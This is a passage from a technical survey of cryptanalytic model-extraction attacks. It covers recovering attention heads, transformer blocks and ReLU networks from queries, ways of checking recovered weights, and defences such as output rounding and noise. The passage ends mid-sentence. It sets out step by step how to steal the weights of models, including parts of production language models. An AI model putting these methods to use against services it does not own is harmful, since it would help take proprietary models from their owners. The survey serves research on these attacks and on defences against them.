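Suppose the attacker sends the two tokens q + cu and q and varies c. If uᵀWq and u·v both happen to be 1, the output is

f = q·v + c/(1 + e⁻ᶜ).

The second term is the SiLU function from the previous section, so even two tokens give a curve with no straight segment. The curve is nearly straight when c is far from zero, because softmax then gives almost all the weight to one token. In a complete block, however, RMS normalisation, which is not linear in pieces either, limits how large the scores can get. It computes

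N(x) = x/√(ε + |x|²/d),

where |x| is the length of x and ε is a small constant, such as 10⁻⁵, that prevents division by zero. The result is always shorter than √d.

*Language Models are Injective* (2025) uses the smoothness of these components to prove that different prompts almost always produce different internal representations. Smoothness is an obstacle to extraction, however, and Wang, Lei and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* that methods based on piecewise linearity do not apply to softmax attention.

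### One token, then two

Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, recover a single attention head by sending very short sequences. If a sequence has only one token, its softmax weight is 1 whatever W is, so the output is x·v. Because this is linear, d queries give all of v.

With two tokens, softmax becomes a sigmoid, which the attacker can invert. Suppose d = 2, v = (2, 1), and the first column of W is (1, −1). The attacker already knows v and sends the tokens (2, 0) and (1, 0). The first token's score exceeds the second's by 1, so its weight is 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.731, and the output is 2 + 2 × 0.731 = 3.462. The attacker subtracts 2 and divides by 2 to get the weight, then inverts the sigmoid to get ln(0.731/0.269) = 1, the column's first entry. Sending (1, 1) and (1, 0) gives an output of 2.269, from which the attacker recovers the second entry,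 −1, in the same way.

Each query gives one linear equation for W, so d² queries are enough. If W has low rank r, as it usually does in practice, the number of queries grows only as rd. Inverting a sigmoid magnifies errors when the weight is close to 0 or 1, so Bhattamishra and colleagues also show how to choose queries that avoid those extremes.

The approach can also remove a feed-forward network that follows the head, if the network uses ReLU and has no biases. Flipping the sign of every token leaves the scores unchanged, because each score is a product of two tokens, so the head's output only changes sign. Since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, subtracting the network's output for the sign-flipped sequence from its original output leaves a linear function of the head's output. This doesn't work with biases, but Wang and colleagues later found a way to handle them.

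### Separating heads with repeated tokens

Transformers add up the contributions of several heads, so an attacker who sees only the sum cannot invert each sigmoid separately. Bhattamishra and colleagues also proved that queries do not always determine the parameters when there are several heads. For example, two heads with the same W always assign the same attention weights, so the output depends only on the sum of their v's.

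In August 2026, Wang and colleagues showed how to recover everything else, as did Kim and Kim (2026) in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*. Both teams merge heads with the same W, discard any whose v's cancel, and recover the rest. They send one token many times and study how the output depends on the number of copies.

In Kim and Kim's version, the attacker sends one copy of q + u followed by m copies of q, then subtracts the output for q alone. The remainder is

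R(m) = c₁r₁/(m + r₁) + c₂r₂/(m + r₂) + …,

with one term per head. For each head, r is e raised to the power uᵀWq, and c is u·v. Suppose there are two heads, with r = 2 and c = 3 for one and r = 4 and c = 1 for the other. One, two, three and four copies give 2.8, 2.167, 1.771 and 1.5. Only one fraction of the right form fits all four values:

R(m) = (10m + 32)/(m² + 6m + 8)

The fraction has poles at m = −2 and m = −4, where its denominator is zero, and these poles give r for each head. The attacker can't send a negative number of copies of a token, but can work out the formula from the four measurements and then evaluate it at any m. The size of the fraction near each pole gives c.

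The attacker repeats this for other choices of u and q, but each calculation gives the heads' values in an unknown order. To match the values that belong to the same head, Kim and Kim use the fact that a head's value of uᵀWq for u₁ + u₂ is the sum of its values for u₁ and u₂. Values from different heads almost never add up this way.

For H heads, this takes 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries, or about four per parameter. With outputs accurate to 180 digits, the attack recovered every head in every test, including models with eight heads and 132,096 parameters. Rounding the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers usually made the attack fail. With three-dimensional tokens, it still recovered 99 of 100 models with two heads, but only one of 100 with four and none with eight. The attacker's calculations still used high precision, so the rounded outputs alone caused the failures.

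Wang and colleagues report much better results with finite precision. They recovered a model with six heads and eight-dimensional tokens to an accuracy of 2⁻⁵¹, close to the limit of 64-bit arithmetic. The queries and numerical method therefore seem to matter a great deal, although both teams tested only synthetic models.

### A complete block

These attacks leave out normalisation and residual connections. Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, attack a block that has two of each. If X is the sequence and x its last token, the block computes

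z = x + attention(X)

F(X) = z + G(N(z)),

where G is the feed-forward network. Attention also normalises its inputs. The attacker sees only F(X), a vector of d numbers, so the output never shows either component alone.

Zheng and colleagues treat G as either a ReLU network with biases or a SwiGLU network without them. A SwiGLU neuron, common in language models, applies SiLU to one weighted sum of its inputs and multiplies the result by another weighted sum.

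Queries cannot reveal all the stored weights. Each head builds its score matrix W from two smaller matrices, and different pairs can have the same product. Two more matrices determine what the head adds to the output, and again only their product matters. The normalisation layers have secret scale factors that merge into neighbouring matrices, as with batch normalisation. The attacker therefore aims to recover a score matrix and a value matrix for each head, along with an equivalent version of G. This follows the earlier rule that when queries cannot separate the factors of a product, the attacker recovers the product as one piece.

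**The aggregate attention map.** The attack first recovers M, the sum of all the heads' value matrices. For a ReLU block, the attacker sets the last token to zero, so every attention score is zero, all attention weights are equal, and the residual connection adds nothing to z. If one of eight tokens is p and the rest are zero, attention returns one eighth of N(p)M. Using two copies of p doubles this output.

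Suppose these two results are (3, 4) and (6, 8). RMS normalisation turns both into almost the same vector, so G adds almost the same amount g each time. The block outputs (3, 4) + g and (6, 8) + g, and subtracting the first from the second leaves almost exactly (3, 4). Normalisation prevented the attacker from using large inputs, but here it makes the unknown feed-forward network's contribution nearly cancel. The constant ε makes the two values of g differ slightly, and Zheng and colleagues correct for this by refitting the same outputs six times. The method assumes that no ReLU switches between the samples.

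For SwiGLU, the approach uses very small inputs instead. Subtracting the output for −x from the output for x cancels the quadratic part of G, and the rest of G shrinks with the cube of the input's size. Attention's output shrinks only linearly, so it dominates the difference.

**The feed-forward network.** When the input is a single token, every head gives that token weight 1, so attention reduces to N(x)M. The attacker can now calculate z and subtract it from the output, which gives the input and output of G for any token they choose.

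For the ReLU version, Zheng and colleagues train a ReLU network with twice as many neurons as G on the collected inputs and outputs. They do not search for critical points, because the small steps of such a search would disappear in the rounding noise of 16-bit arithmetic, and normalisation bends the straight lines along which the attacker would search. If the trained network agrees exactly with G throughout some region, it must bend wherever G bends there, and any extra bends must cancel. The attacker merges neurons that share a boundary, keeps the boundaries that matter most, and solves linear equations to find the active side of each. Boundaries between linear regions therefore still identify the neurons, but the attacker finds them by training. For SwiGLU, the attacker also trains a wider network, then calculates its curvature to find the neurons' directions.

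To separate the heads, the attacker needs attention's output for longer sequences, but G and the second normalisation obscure it. The attacker therefore queries a sequence and its sign-reversed version, whose z is exactly the negative of the original's. Since G is now known, the two outputs give enough equations to solve for z in ordinary cases. If a direct solution fails, the attacker starts from a sequence of identical tokens, where z is already known, and gradually changes the tokens.

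A sequence with the tokens q + 2w and q then gives, after subtracting the known part (q + w)M, the sum over heads of

tanh(qSwᵀ) · wC,

where q and w are row vectors and S and C are a head's score and value matrices. If the attacker knows every C, they also know every vector wC, and a single output vector is enough to find all the tanh values. Inverting tanh gives one linear equation for each S. This is the two-token method again, but with a vector output that can serve all the heads at once.

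The attacker has to find the C's first. Zheng and colleagues use seven-token sequences arranged symmetrically around q. Changing q alters how strongly each head responds to a small change, but not the direction in which the head moves the output. The attacker can therefore compare the responses at several values of q and recover these directions as eigenvectors of known matrices. Two-token queries then cancel all heads but one and give the remaining head's value matrix. This avoids calculating poles, which Zheng and colleagues consider numerically fragile.

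**Joint refinement.** Finally, the attacker adjusts the recovered parameters, first those of attention alone and then those of attention and G together, so that the copy matches the complete block's outputs. Both stages reuse the same queries.

### Results from 64-bit to 16-bit arithmetic

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and every run succeeded. The largest blocks had 256-dimensional tokens, eight heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons. The table gives relative errors for the largest ReLU block, which had 788,224 parameters. FP64, FP32 and FP16 are the usual 64-, 32- and 16-bit floating-point formats, and BF16 is a 16-bit format with only eight significant binary digits.

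| Target's arithmetic | Worst neuron | Worst head | Block output |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| FP32 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| FP16 | 1.2% | 0.14% | 0.08% |
| BF16 | 3.1% | 1.1% | 0.66% |

Across all blocks, the output error was at most 0.11% in FP16 and 0.82% in BF16. A single rounding to BF16 can change a number by about 0.4%, so the copy's error is close to the rounding noise in the target's calculations. Qaiss and colleagues had argued that extraction from queries needs high precision. This attack needs much less precision because it compares outputs for widely separated inputs instead of measuring tiny changes.

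Recovering the largest SwiGLU block, which had 1,049,088 parameters, took 268,088 queries, or 0.26 per parameter, except in FP16, where it took more. More than two thirds of these queries went to separating the heads and recovering their matrices. The largest ReLU block took 0.47 queries per parameter. Carlini and colleagues needed 30 per parameter in 2020, but each of their queries returned only one number, while each query here returns 256. The attacker therefore received about 65 numbers per parameter for the SwiGLU block and 120 for the ReLU block.

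All the targets had random weights, which is probably an easy case. The method needs the heads to respond in different directions and the neurons to have distinct boundaries that the queries can reach. Random weights make this likely, but training can produce neurons that are similar or rarely switch, and such neurons slowed the attacks on ordinary ReLU networks. Zheng and colleagues measured the output error on random sequences of five tokens, so their results do not show how well a copy of a trained block would process text.

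### More than one layer

Lin, Ma and colleagues posted *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multilayer Transformers* in November 2026. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the attack recovers an equivalent copy of a multilayer transformer with RMS normalisation, residual connections and SwiGLU networks. It separates the layers by changing the scale of the input and reconstructs their interactions from the coefficients of the response. It also handles rotary positional encodings, which make attention scores depend on the distance between tokens, if the attacker knows the encoding.

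Lin and colleagues' attack needs the final vector at every position, while Zheng and colleagues use only the one at the last position. Lin and colleagues' target models were also small and synthetic, and ran in 128-bit arithmetic. Their attack extends extraction to several layers, while Zheng and colleagues' attack covers a single block but works at much lower precision and on a larger component. Nobody seems to have combined these advantages, and Zheng and colleagues leave multiple blocks, positional encodings and trained language models to future work.

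### How far this is from a deployed language model

A text service accepts only text, which it converts into vectors from a fixed list, one for each token in the vocabulary. An attacker can repeat a word, but normally cannot send a zero vector, reverse a vector's sign or move it slightly in a chosen direction. Even for repeated words, the formula for R(m) fails if positional encodings give the copies different scores. The service also returns text or word probabilities after many blocks, not the output vector of one block.

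Extraction is much easier when internal values are exposed. Some systems use cryptography to keep the user's input and the model's weights private, but save time by letting the user's computer handle the nonlinear steps. The user then sees internal values in a shuffled order. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) shows how to align the shuffled values from different queries and use them to recover weights. For the trained language models Pythia-70m and GPT-2, the queries cost about $1. Trained transformers are therefore not inherently difficult to extract, but users of an ordinary text service do not see these internal values.

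In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the width and output projection of production language models from the models' normal outputs. The output projection is the matrix that turns the final internal vector into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Bhattamishra and colleagues describe this setting as more challenging and realistic than their own, although the attack reveals less of the model.

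The output projection is vulnerable because it is linear and its matrix has far more rows than columns. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a width of 2,000, each complete list of scores contains 50,000 numbers, but every list is a combination of the matrix's 2,000 columns. An attacker who collects more than 2,000 varied lists finds that only 2,000 are independent, which reveals the width. The lists also determine the matrix up to an unknown invertible 2,000 × 2,000 factor, because applying that factor to the model's final vector and canceling it in the projection would leave the scores unchanged. The attack works with ordinary text and does not require linear regions.

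Later attacks reach deeper components, but those on attention and complete blocks have so far used synthetic models and freely chosen input vectors. An attacker who sees every raw score could use the projection recovered in the 2024 result to calculate the final internal vector, up to the same unknown factor, but still couldn't submit the token vectors that the newer attacks require.

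## How is a decomposition checked?

Published attacks measure success in different ways. Zheng and colleagues report the error in each head and neuron of a transformer block, while Hasan and Vassilev report how often a classifier keeps its labels when they replace one component. These measures aren't interchangeable, and an attacker can't use all of them, because an attacker can only compare a copy with the answers to queries, whereas a researcher testing an attack also has the true weights. The weakest checks test a single boundary, stronger ones test a whole layer, and the strongest test the whole network.

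### Checks on one boundary

The second difference f(x + δ) + f(x − δ) − 2f(x) is zero inside a linear region, so a value clearly above rounding error proves that the supposed region contains a boundary. But the second difference can also be zero when there is a boundary. For example, the two-neuron network f = 2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) − ReLU(3x₁ − x₂) + 1 equals 1 at (−1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so its second difference at (0, 1) with a step of 1 along x₁ is zero, although the segment crosses both neurons' boundaries. A step of 0.1 gives 0.2 and exposes the first neuron's boundary.

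Even with short steps, an attacker misses a boundary if a later layer removes its effect on the output. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that in almost every fully connected ReLU network this happens only where all the neurons of some layer are inactive. The output is constant around such points, so the attacker can treat a slope of zero as a warning.

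The next check is whether the critical points assigned to one neuron fit one hyperplane. A small residual is weak evidence if the points are close together. For example, the points (2, 0) and (1.998, 0.001) both lie on the boundary of h₁, which has weights (1, 2). If a measurement error moves the second point to (1.998, 0.002), a line still fits both points perfectly, but its weights are (1, 1). The same error at (0, 1), which is much farther from (2, 0), would change the weights only to (1.001, 2).

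Biswas and colleagues prove a general version for the directions that a label-only attacker measures at dual points. Let ε be the total measurement error, and let δ here be the smallest non-zero singular value of the exact equations, which is large when the directions are well spread. The sine of the angle between the true and recovered weights is at most 2ε/δ. With ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the angle is at most about one degree. To use this bound, the attacker needs a trustworthy upper limit on ε and cannot get one from a good fit.

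Agreement between separate measurements is better evidence. Overlapping signatures from one neuron must be proportional, although signatures from a deeper neuron can pass this check too. In a convolutional layer, neurons at different positions must also give the same kernel. Each kernel in LeNet-5's first layer has 784 neurons, so a random error in one of them is easy to spot. Neither comparison can determine the sign, because the signatures would still agree if all their signs were flipped.

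### Checks on a layer

A wrong sign or a missing neuron in one layer should make the equations for the next layer inconsistent, and the physical attack uses this to choose its signs. The check requires more equations than unknowns. In that attack's example, three critical points ruled out the wrong signs, but two would not have been enough because a line can be fitted through any two points.

The choice of points also matters. Reversing a neuron with sum z changes its output from ReLU(z) to ReLU(−z) = ReLU(z) − z. The error has size |z|, so it is tiny near the neuron's boundary, where the attacker has collected many points. Similarly, a missing neuron causes no error at points where it is inactive.

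Wrong signs are even harder to detect from the labels. Biswas and colleagues show that if later layers magnify a change by at most a factor L, one wrong sign cannot change the label wherever the top two scores differ by more than 2L|z|. This matters most for the last hidden layer, because there is no later layer of neurons where a mistake could show up.

### Agreement on sampled inputs

A tester can check a complete copy by sending it and the original the same new inputs. If the two agree on all of n random inputs, the tester can be 95% confident that they disagree on less than about 3/n of inputs from the same distribution, or 0.06% for n = 5,000. This holds only if nobody used the test inputs to build or select the copy.

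Such a copy can still lack a whole neuron. Suppose we add a third neuron, h₃ = ReLU(100x₁ + 100x₂ − 199), to the two-neuron network, with output weight 1. Test inputs come from the unit square, where h₃ is active only in the corner triangle x₁ + x₂ > 1.99, which covers 0.005% of the square. A copy without h₃ is exactly right everywhere else, so it has a 95% chance of matching the original on all of 1,000 random inputs. At (1, 1), however, the copy outputs 1 and the original outputs 2.

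Comparing labels would never reveal the mistake on this square, because both outputs are positive throughout the triangle and so give the label "yes". With ten inputs instead of two, the corresponding corner would contain fewer than one in 10²⁶ random points, so random testing would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who can query outside the square would still find h₃ easily, because its boundary is a full line that nearly every long search line crosses.

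### High agreement with wrong weights, and the reverse

Biswas and colleagues measured how far a copy's agreement with the original network can diverge from the recovery of its weights. They extracted neurons' directions from trained networks, estimated the biases, searched for the neurons' signs, and trained the remaining parameters on the original's labels. In the table, the synthetic networks have four hidden layers of 64 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 networks have four hidden layers of 256, 256, 256 and 64 neurons. "Wider inputs" are random inputs spread over or beyond the range of the data. The look-alike learned from labels without the extracted directions.

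| Network | Directions accepted | Correct signs | Label agreement | Agreement on wider inputs | Look-alike's label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 43% | 100% |
| Synthetic data, leaky ReLU | 226 of 256 | 50% | 100% | 28% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 53% | 56.40% | 34% | 50.33% |
| CIFAR-10, leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 54% | 58.29% | 34% | 52.86% |

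The synthetic ReLU copy agrees with the original on every label, even though it has barely half the directions right and its signs are no better than chance. The task is so easy that the look-alike also scores 100%, so this test cannot be used to distinguish good weights from bad ones. In a separate run, training the output layer raised agreement on this network from 14% to 100% before any sign search. Testing on wider inputs shows that the copy differs from the original, but a high score there would not prove that the weights are right either.

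In the last row, by contrast, the attack accepted 97% of the directions, but the copy agrees with the original on only 58.29% of images. A direction doesn't include the neuron's sign or bias, and about half the signs were wrong. The directions still seem to have helped, since the copy scored about five percentage points higher than the look-alike. The 58.29% may be slightly too high, because the same images were used to decide when to stop training.

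An attacker with only labels would not get the 97%, because the code read the gaps between class scores, exact gradients, the values of hidden neurons and the true weights of earlier layers. For leaky ReLU, the code also accepted a direction only if it was close enough to the true one. Biswas and colleagues therefore call this assisted extraction. When they removed only the score gaps in another experiment, the number of accepted directions in the synthetic ReLU network fell from 142 to 24.

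They also tried finding signs without reading the original's weights, although the directions still came from assisted extraction. Only 46% of the signs were right, compared with 69% when the search could read those weights. After training, the copies still agreed with the originals on an average of 99.66% of inputs. The later training used only labels, but the whole procedure is not a label-only attack because its starting point contained privileged information.

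### Bounds that hold for every input

A bound over all inputs rules out a hidden corner like the one where h₃ is active. Someone who has both sets of weights can calculate such a bound layer by layer. Biswas and colleagues use the formula

Uᵢ = ‖Âᵢ‖·Uᵢ₋₁ + ‖Âᵢ − Aᵢ‖·Bᵢ₋₁ + ‖b̂ᵢ − bᵢ‖,

where Aᵢ and bᵢ are the true weights and biases of layer i, and the hats mark the copy's. Uᵢ limits the error in the layer's outputs, and Bᵢ₋₁ limits the size of its true inputs. The norm ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. ReLU needs no term of its own because it never moves two numbers further apart.

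Suppose a network has one input x between −1 and 1, one neuron ReLU(2x), and an output weight of 3. If the copy has 2.01 in place of 2, the neuron's output is off by at most 0.01 and the final output by at most 0.03. The error reaches 0.03 at x = 1, so this bound is exact. If every score from a copied classifier is within V of the original's, the two give the same label wherever the original's top two scores differ by more than 2V.

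In deep networks, the bound can be too loose to be useful, so a large bound does not prove that the copy is bad. If seven later layers could each stretch a vector threefold, the bound would multiply an early error by 3⁷ = 2,187, even if the error never grew that much on any actual input.

An error bound that covers all inputs can be much larger than one that covers nearly all of them. For their 40-20-10-10-1 network, Carlini and colleagues give a bound of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ if they exclude one input in a billion and 9 × 10⁻⁸, about 300 times larger, if they exclude none. For the shallower 784-128-1 network, the all-input bound is only three times larger. Random testing could not easily replace the all-input bound, because a tester would need about three billion inputs without a failure to support even the claim about all but one input in a billion.

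### When the right weights are not unique

The most direct test compares the recovered weights with the original ones, after putting the neurons in the same order and on the same scale. If every weight and bias is accurate enough, the copy must be accurate too. But a copy with large weight errors can still be accurate, because some networks have hidden symmetries. These are changes to the weights, other than reordering and positive rescaling, that leave the output the same at every input.

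For example, let a = ReLU(1 − x) and p = ReLU(x − 1) feed a neuron q = ReLU(a + w·p − 1), where w is negative. Whenever p is active, a is zero and q is inactive, so w never affects the output. If the original network has w = −1, a copy with w = −100 gives the same output for every input, although comparing the weights gives an error of 99.

A neuron's sign can be ambiguous too. The sums ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) are equal whenever x₁ and x₂ are non-negative. At (3, 1), both equal 7. The first neuron's weights have opposite signs in the two sums, and the second neuron, which is always active, offsets the change. This can happen in any layer after the first, because those layers receive only non-negative inputs from ReLU. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) describes these sign changes in general.

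Such versions give the same output on every query, so either one is a working copy. But a researcher who measures only weight error may count a perfect copy as a failure.

*Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) lists several causes. One is a pair of connected neurons that are never active together, like p and q. Another is a neuron that is never active, and a third is a later layer that erases differences created by an earlier one. Finally, if a layer's outputs always lie in a flat subspace, a neuron in the next layer can have different weights with the same effect. This is the rank deficiency of deep networks, but it holds in every region, so critical points from other regions can't resolve the ambiguity.

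### What the uniqueness theorems cover

Several theorems show that some networks have no hidden symmetries. *Functional vs. Parametric Equivalence of ReLU Networks* (Phuong and Lampert, 2020) considers fully connected networks with one output, at least two neurons in each hidden layer, and no layer wider than the one before it. For each such architecture, Phuong and Lampert construct a network whose function on a bounded region determines its weights up to the order and scaling of its neurons, at least among non-degenerate networks of the same shape. In their construction, enough boundaries from later layers bend at each first-layer boundary to identify it as belonging to the first layer. They then remove that layer and repeat the argument.

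According to their abstract, reordering and rescaling are the only weight changes that preserve the function. This is true of changes that work for every network of a given shape, but an individual network can have others, as Rolnick and Körding also point out.

Grigsby and colleagues proved a similar result for networks whose hidden layers are all at least as wide as the input, such as 10-20-20-1. In each of these architectures, the networks without hidden symmetries form a set of positive measure, so randomly chosen weights have a nonzero chance of having none. Neither theorem covers a network that widens and then narrows below its input size, such as 10-20-5-5-1. Grillo and Montúfar covered this case in May 2026. They require only that the input and every hidden layer be at least two wide, and their uniqueness result holds among all networks of the same shape, including degenerate ones.

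These theorems guarantee that some networks have unique weights, but not that a particular trained network does. Grillo and Montúfar also construct a range of networks that have hidden symmetries even though no neuron can be removed, so removing redundant neurons is not enough to make the weights unique. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021) studies which conditions guarantee uniqueness for a given network. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) considers when finitely many samples can be enough, which is closer to an attacker's situation.

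Hidden symmetries may be common in deep networks. Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random networks of each size and estimated the number of independent ways small weight changes could alter each network's function. The maximum is the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. With three hidden layers, 25%, 48% and 66% of networks reached the maximum at widths of 5, 10 and 15. With five hidden layers, only 1%, 3% and 5% did. The method samples a finite number of inputs, so it can underestimate these shares. It also cannot detect an isolated alternative set of weights, such as one with a reversed sign. The experiments did not include trained networks.

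Checking the layers separately isn't enough either. Gegenfurtner and colleagues construct networks in which each pair of consecutive layers has unique weights but the whole network does not. For a class of networks with two hidden layers, they also give a polynomial-time method for deciding whether two sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A researcher could use it to avoid mistaking a hidden symmetry for an error, but recovered weights contain rounding errors, so they will rarely compute exactly the same function as the originals.

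### Questions to ask of a published claim

A headline such as "recovered a network" can describe very different experiments, so a reader should check a few details:

- **Did the attack use its own results for earlier layers?** If the researchers supplied the true weights, the test does not show how errors build up.
- **Did it recover the output layer?** Without one, there is no complete copy. If the attacker trained it on labels, good agreement may owe more to training than to the recovered weights.
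- **Did the attacker know the architecture?** All the attacks in the table assume this.
- **Were the target's weights trained or random?** Training on real data usually makes recovery harder. Training on random data is a third case, which authors sometimes shorten to "random".
- **Did the attack read anything besides the answers to queries?** A low query count means little if the code also read gradients or hidden values.

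| Result | Earlier layers | Output layer | Target's weights | Help beyond queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues, 784-128-1 | own results | recovered | trained on MNIST | none |
| Foerster and colleagues, third layer of a 784-16-16-16-1 network | assumed correct | not included | trained on MNIST | true earlier layers |
| Chen and colleagues, reduced LeNet-5 | own results | recovered | trained on MNIST | none |
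| Chen and colleagues, full LeNet-5 | own results | not included | trained on MNIST | none |
| Carlini and colleagues, label-only attack of 2025 | assumed correct | not included | trained on CIFAR-10 | boundary directions from the true weights |
| Coqueret and colleagues, MobileNet | own results | trained on labels | trained on CIFAR-10 | simulated, error-free readings of neuron states |
| Zheng and colleagues, transformer block | own results | none in a single block | random | none |
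| Biswas and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | true weights | trained on labels | trained on CIFAR-10 | score gaps, gradients, hidden values and weights |

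## Do rounding, noise and defensive training hide the boundaries?

Extraction attacks work out weights from small changes in a network's output. An owner could try to hide those changes by rounding the output, adding noise to it, or training the network so that its neurons are hard to tell apart. The owner could also return only labels, or restrict which queries customers may send.

### How long a step can be

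Floating-point arithmetic rounds numbers even when no defence is in place. A 32-bit floating-point number stores 23 binary digits in its significand, the part that holds the digits, and a 64-bit number stores 52 (Tsao and Talbot, 2026, *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*). The usual 16-bit format stores ten. Neighbouring numbers between 1 and 2 are therefore about 10⁻⁷ apart in 32-bit arithmetic, 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ in 64-bit and 0.001 in 16-bit.

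Call this gap u. At the critical point (0, 1) of the two-neuron network, the output is 1, and a short step of ε along x₁ gives a second difference of 2ε. The calculation adds two outputs and subtracts a third twice. Rounding can shift each output by up to u/2, so the result can be off by as much as 2u, a relative error of u/ε. Halving the step therefore doubles the relative error.

| Step ε | Correct second difference | Largest error, 64-bit | Largest error, 32-bit | Largest error, 16-bit |
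|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.00002 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.2% | no change visible |
| 0.001 | 0.002 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.012% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00012% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 1 | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |

Longer steps help until they cross another boundary. Here h₂ switches at x₁ = 1/3, so a step of 0.5 gives a second difference of 0.5 instead of 1, even with exact outputs. In a larger network the next boundary is usually much closer. If it were 0.001 away, 64-bit outputs would still give about twelve correct digits, but 16-bit outputs would give almost none.

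Abad and colleagues ran into this limit when they widened each measuring interval as far as possible. Wider intervals can improve the estimates, but at low precision the test that checks whether an interval stays inside one region sometimes accepts one that crosses a boundary, which makes the estimates worse.

Solving the equations for later layers can magnify the errors further. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 error analysis by Xu, Zhang and Wang that documents this problem for cryptanalytic extraction. They add that more precise calculation afterwards can't restore digits missing from the answers. In the slides for their 2020 attack, Carlini and colleagues limit their claim to 64-bit networks with "fully precise inputs and outputs". But low precision doesn't stop every attack, since Zheng and colleagues recovered 16-bit transformer blocks by comparing widely separated inputs.

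### Rounding on purpose

Well before anyone attacked networks this way, *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) tested rounding against attacks that solve equations for a model's parameters. Rounding the scores to two or three decimal places weakened these attacks, but they still did far better than training a copy on labels alone.

Noman, Vukelic and Jasuja tested rounding against the 2020 attack in *Output Rounding Is Not a Free Defense Against Cryptanalytic Neural Network Extraction*, a 2026 course report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The network calculates at full precision, but the service rounds each answer to the nearest multiple of 2¹⁻ᴺ, which is 1/128 when N = 8. The original attack succeeded on eight of nine small networks without rounding and on none with N = 32 or less. Noman and colleagues attribute the failures to the attack's reliance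 on output differences of about 10⁻¹¹ or smaller, which the rounding erases.

They then designed an attack for rounded outputs. Along a line, the rounded output is a staircase, and the attacker can estimate the slope by counting the stairs between two distant points. In the two-neuron network with x₂ = 1, the output rises with slope 2 from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 1/3. With N = 8 it climbs about 85 stairs, so miscounting by one stair changes the estimated slope by about 1%. The attacker widens the interval until it contains at least 64 stairs, checks the midpoint for a bend, and compares the slopes of neighbouring regions as usual. If the region were a hundred times narrower, the output would climb less than one stair and the method would fail.

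The table shows how much rounding degrades the output for the user and how often each attack succeeded. The adapted attack's results are for six networks with one hidden layer.

| N | Gap between possible outputs | Average error for the user | Original attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| 16 | 0.00003 | 0.0005% | 0 of 9 | 1 of 6 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.1% | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |
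| 4 | 0.125 | a few percent | 0 of 9 | 0 of 6 |

The error at N = 32 is about one part in ten billion, which few users would notice. That is about a million times larger than 64-bit rounding noise, although Noman and colleagues describe it as smaller.

Rounding still forces the attacker to use many more queries and accept a less accurate copy. An extraction counted as a success if the copy's average error was below 50% of the average output. That is a very loose standard compared with the 2020 attack's error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ on a network of about 100,000 parameters. The best copies at N = 32 had errors of about 0.01%. On an 80-40-1 network, however, the adapted attack used 7.7 million queries at N = 32 and left an error of 12%. At N = 16, it used 31.5 million queries and the error was 68%. The 2020 attack had recovered a slightly larger network, 80-40-20-1, almost exactly with 370,000 queries.

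The advice that N = 8 is safe conflicts with one of their own results. In a preliminary test on a single 10-15-15-1 network, the adapted attack still worked at N = 8, with an error of 11%, and failed only at N = 4. This result is enough to reject N = 8 as a general rule, though a test on one network can't establish which setting is safe.

It is also doubtful that any setting is safe. Rounding makes the output coarse, but an attacker can still use bisection to locate precisely the edge of each stair, where the rounded output jumps. Along each edge the unrounded output has one fixed value, just as f = 0 along the label border in the yes/no example, and the edge bends at neurons' boundaries in the same way. An attacker could therefore apply the label-only methods to the edges, though Noman and colleagues did not try this.

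Output rounding was compared with rounding the weights. The original attack still worked with 16-bit weights, because a network with rounded weights is also piecewise linear, but it failed with 8-bit weights.

### Noise

Noman and colleagues discuss noise but do not test it. If every answer contains fresh random noise that averages to zero, the attacker can repeat each query and average the answers. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.001, a second difference at (0, 1) with a step of 0.1 has a typical error of about 1.2%. Repeating each query 10,000 times reduces this to 0.012%, because the error falls with the square root of the number of repetitions.

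A service could instead add the same noise whenever it receives the same input, so repeating a query would reveal nothing new. But the attacker could query many nearby inputs in one linear region and fit a single affine map to the answers, which should average out the noise if it varies from input to input. Noise with a consistent bias would be harder to remove, but Noman and colleagues warn that its effect on honest users would also be harder to limit.

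### Training neurons to be alike

A defence from North Carolina State University changes the network instead of its answers. NC State (2025) announced it as the first defence against cryptanalytic attacks, although *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models* had already proposed one against extraction. Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, add a penalty to the training objective:

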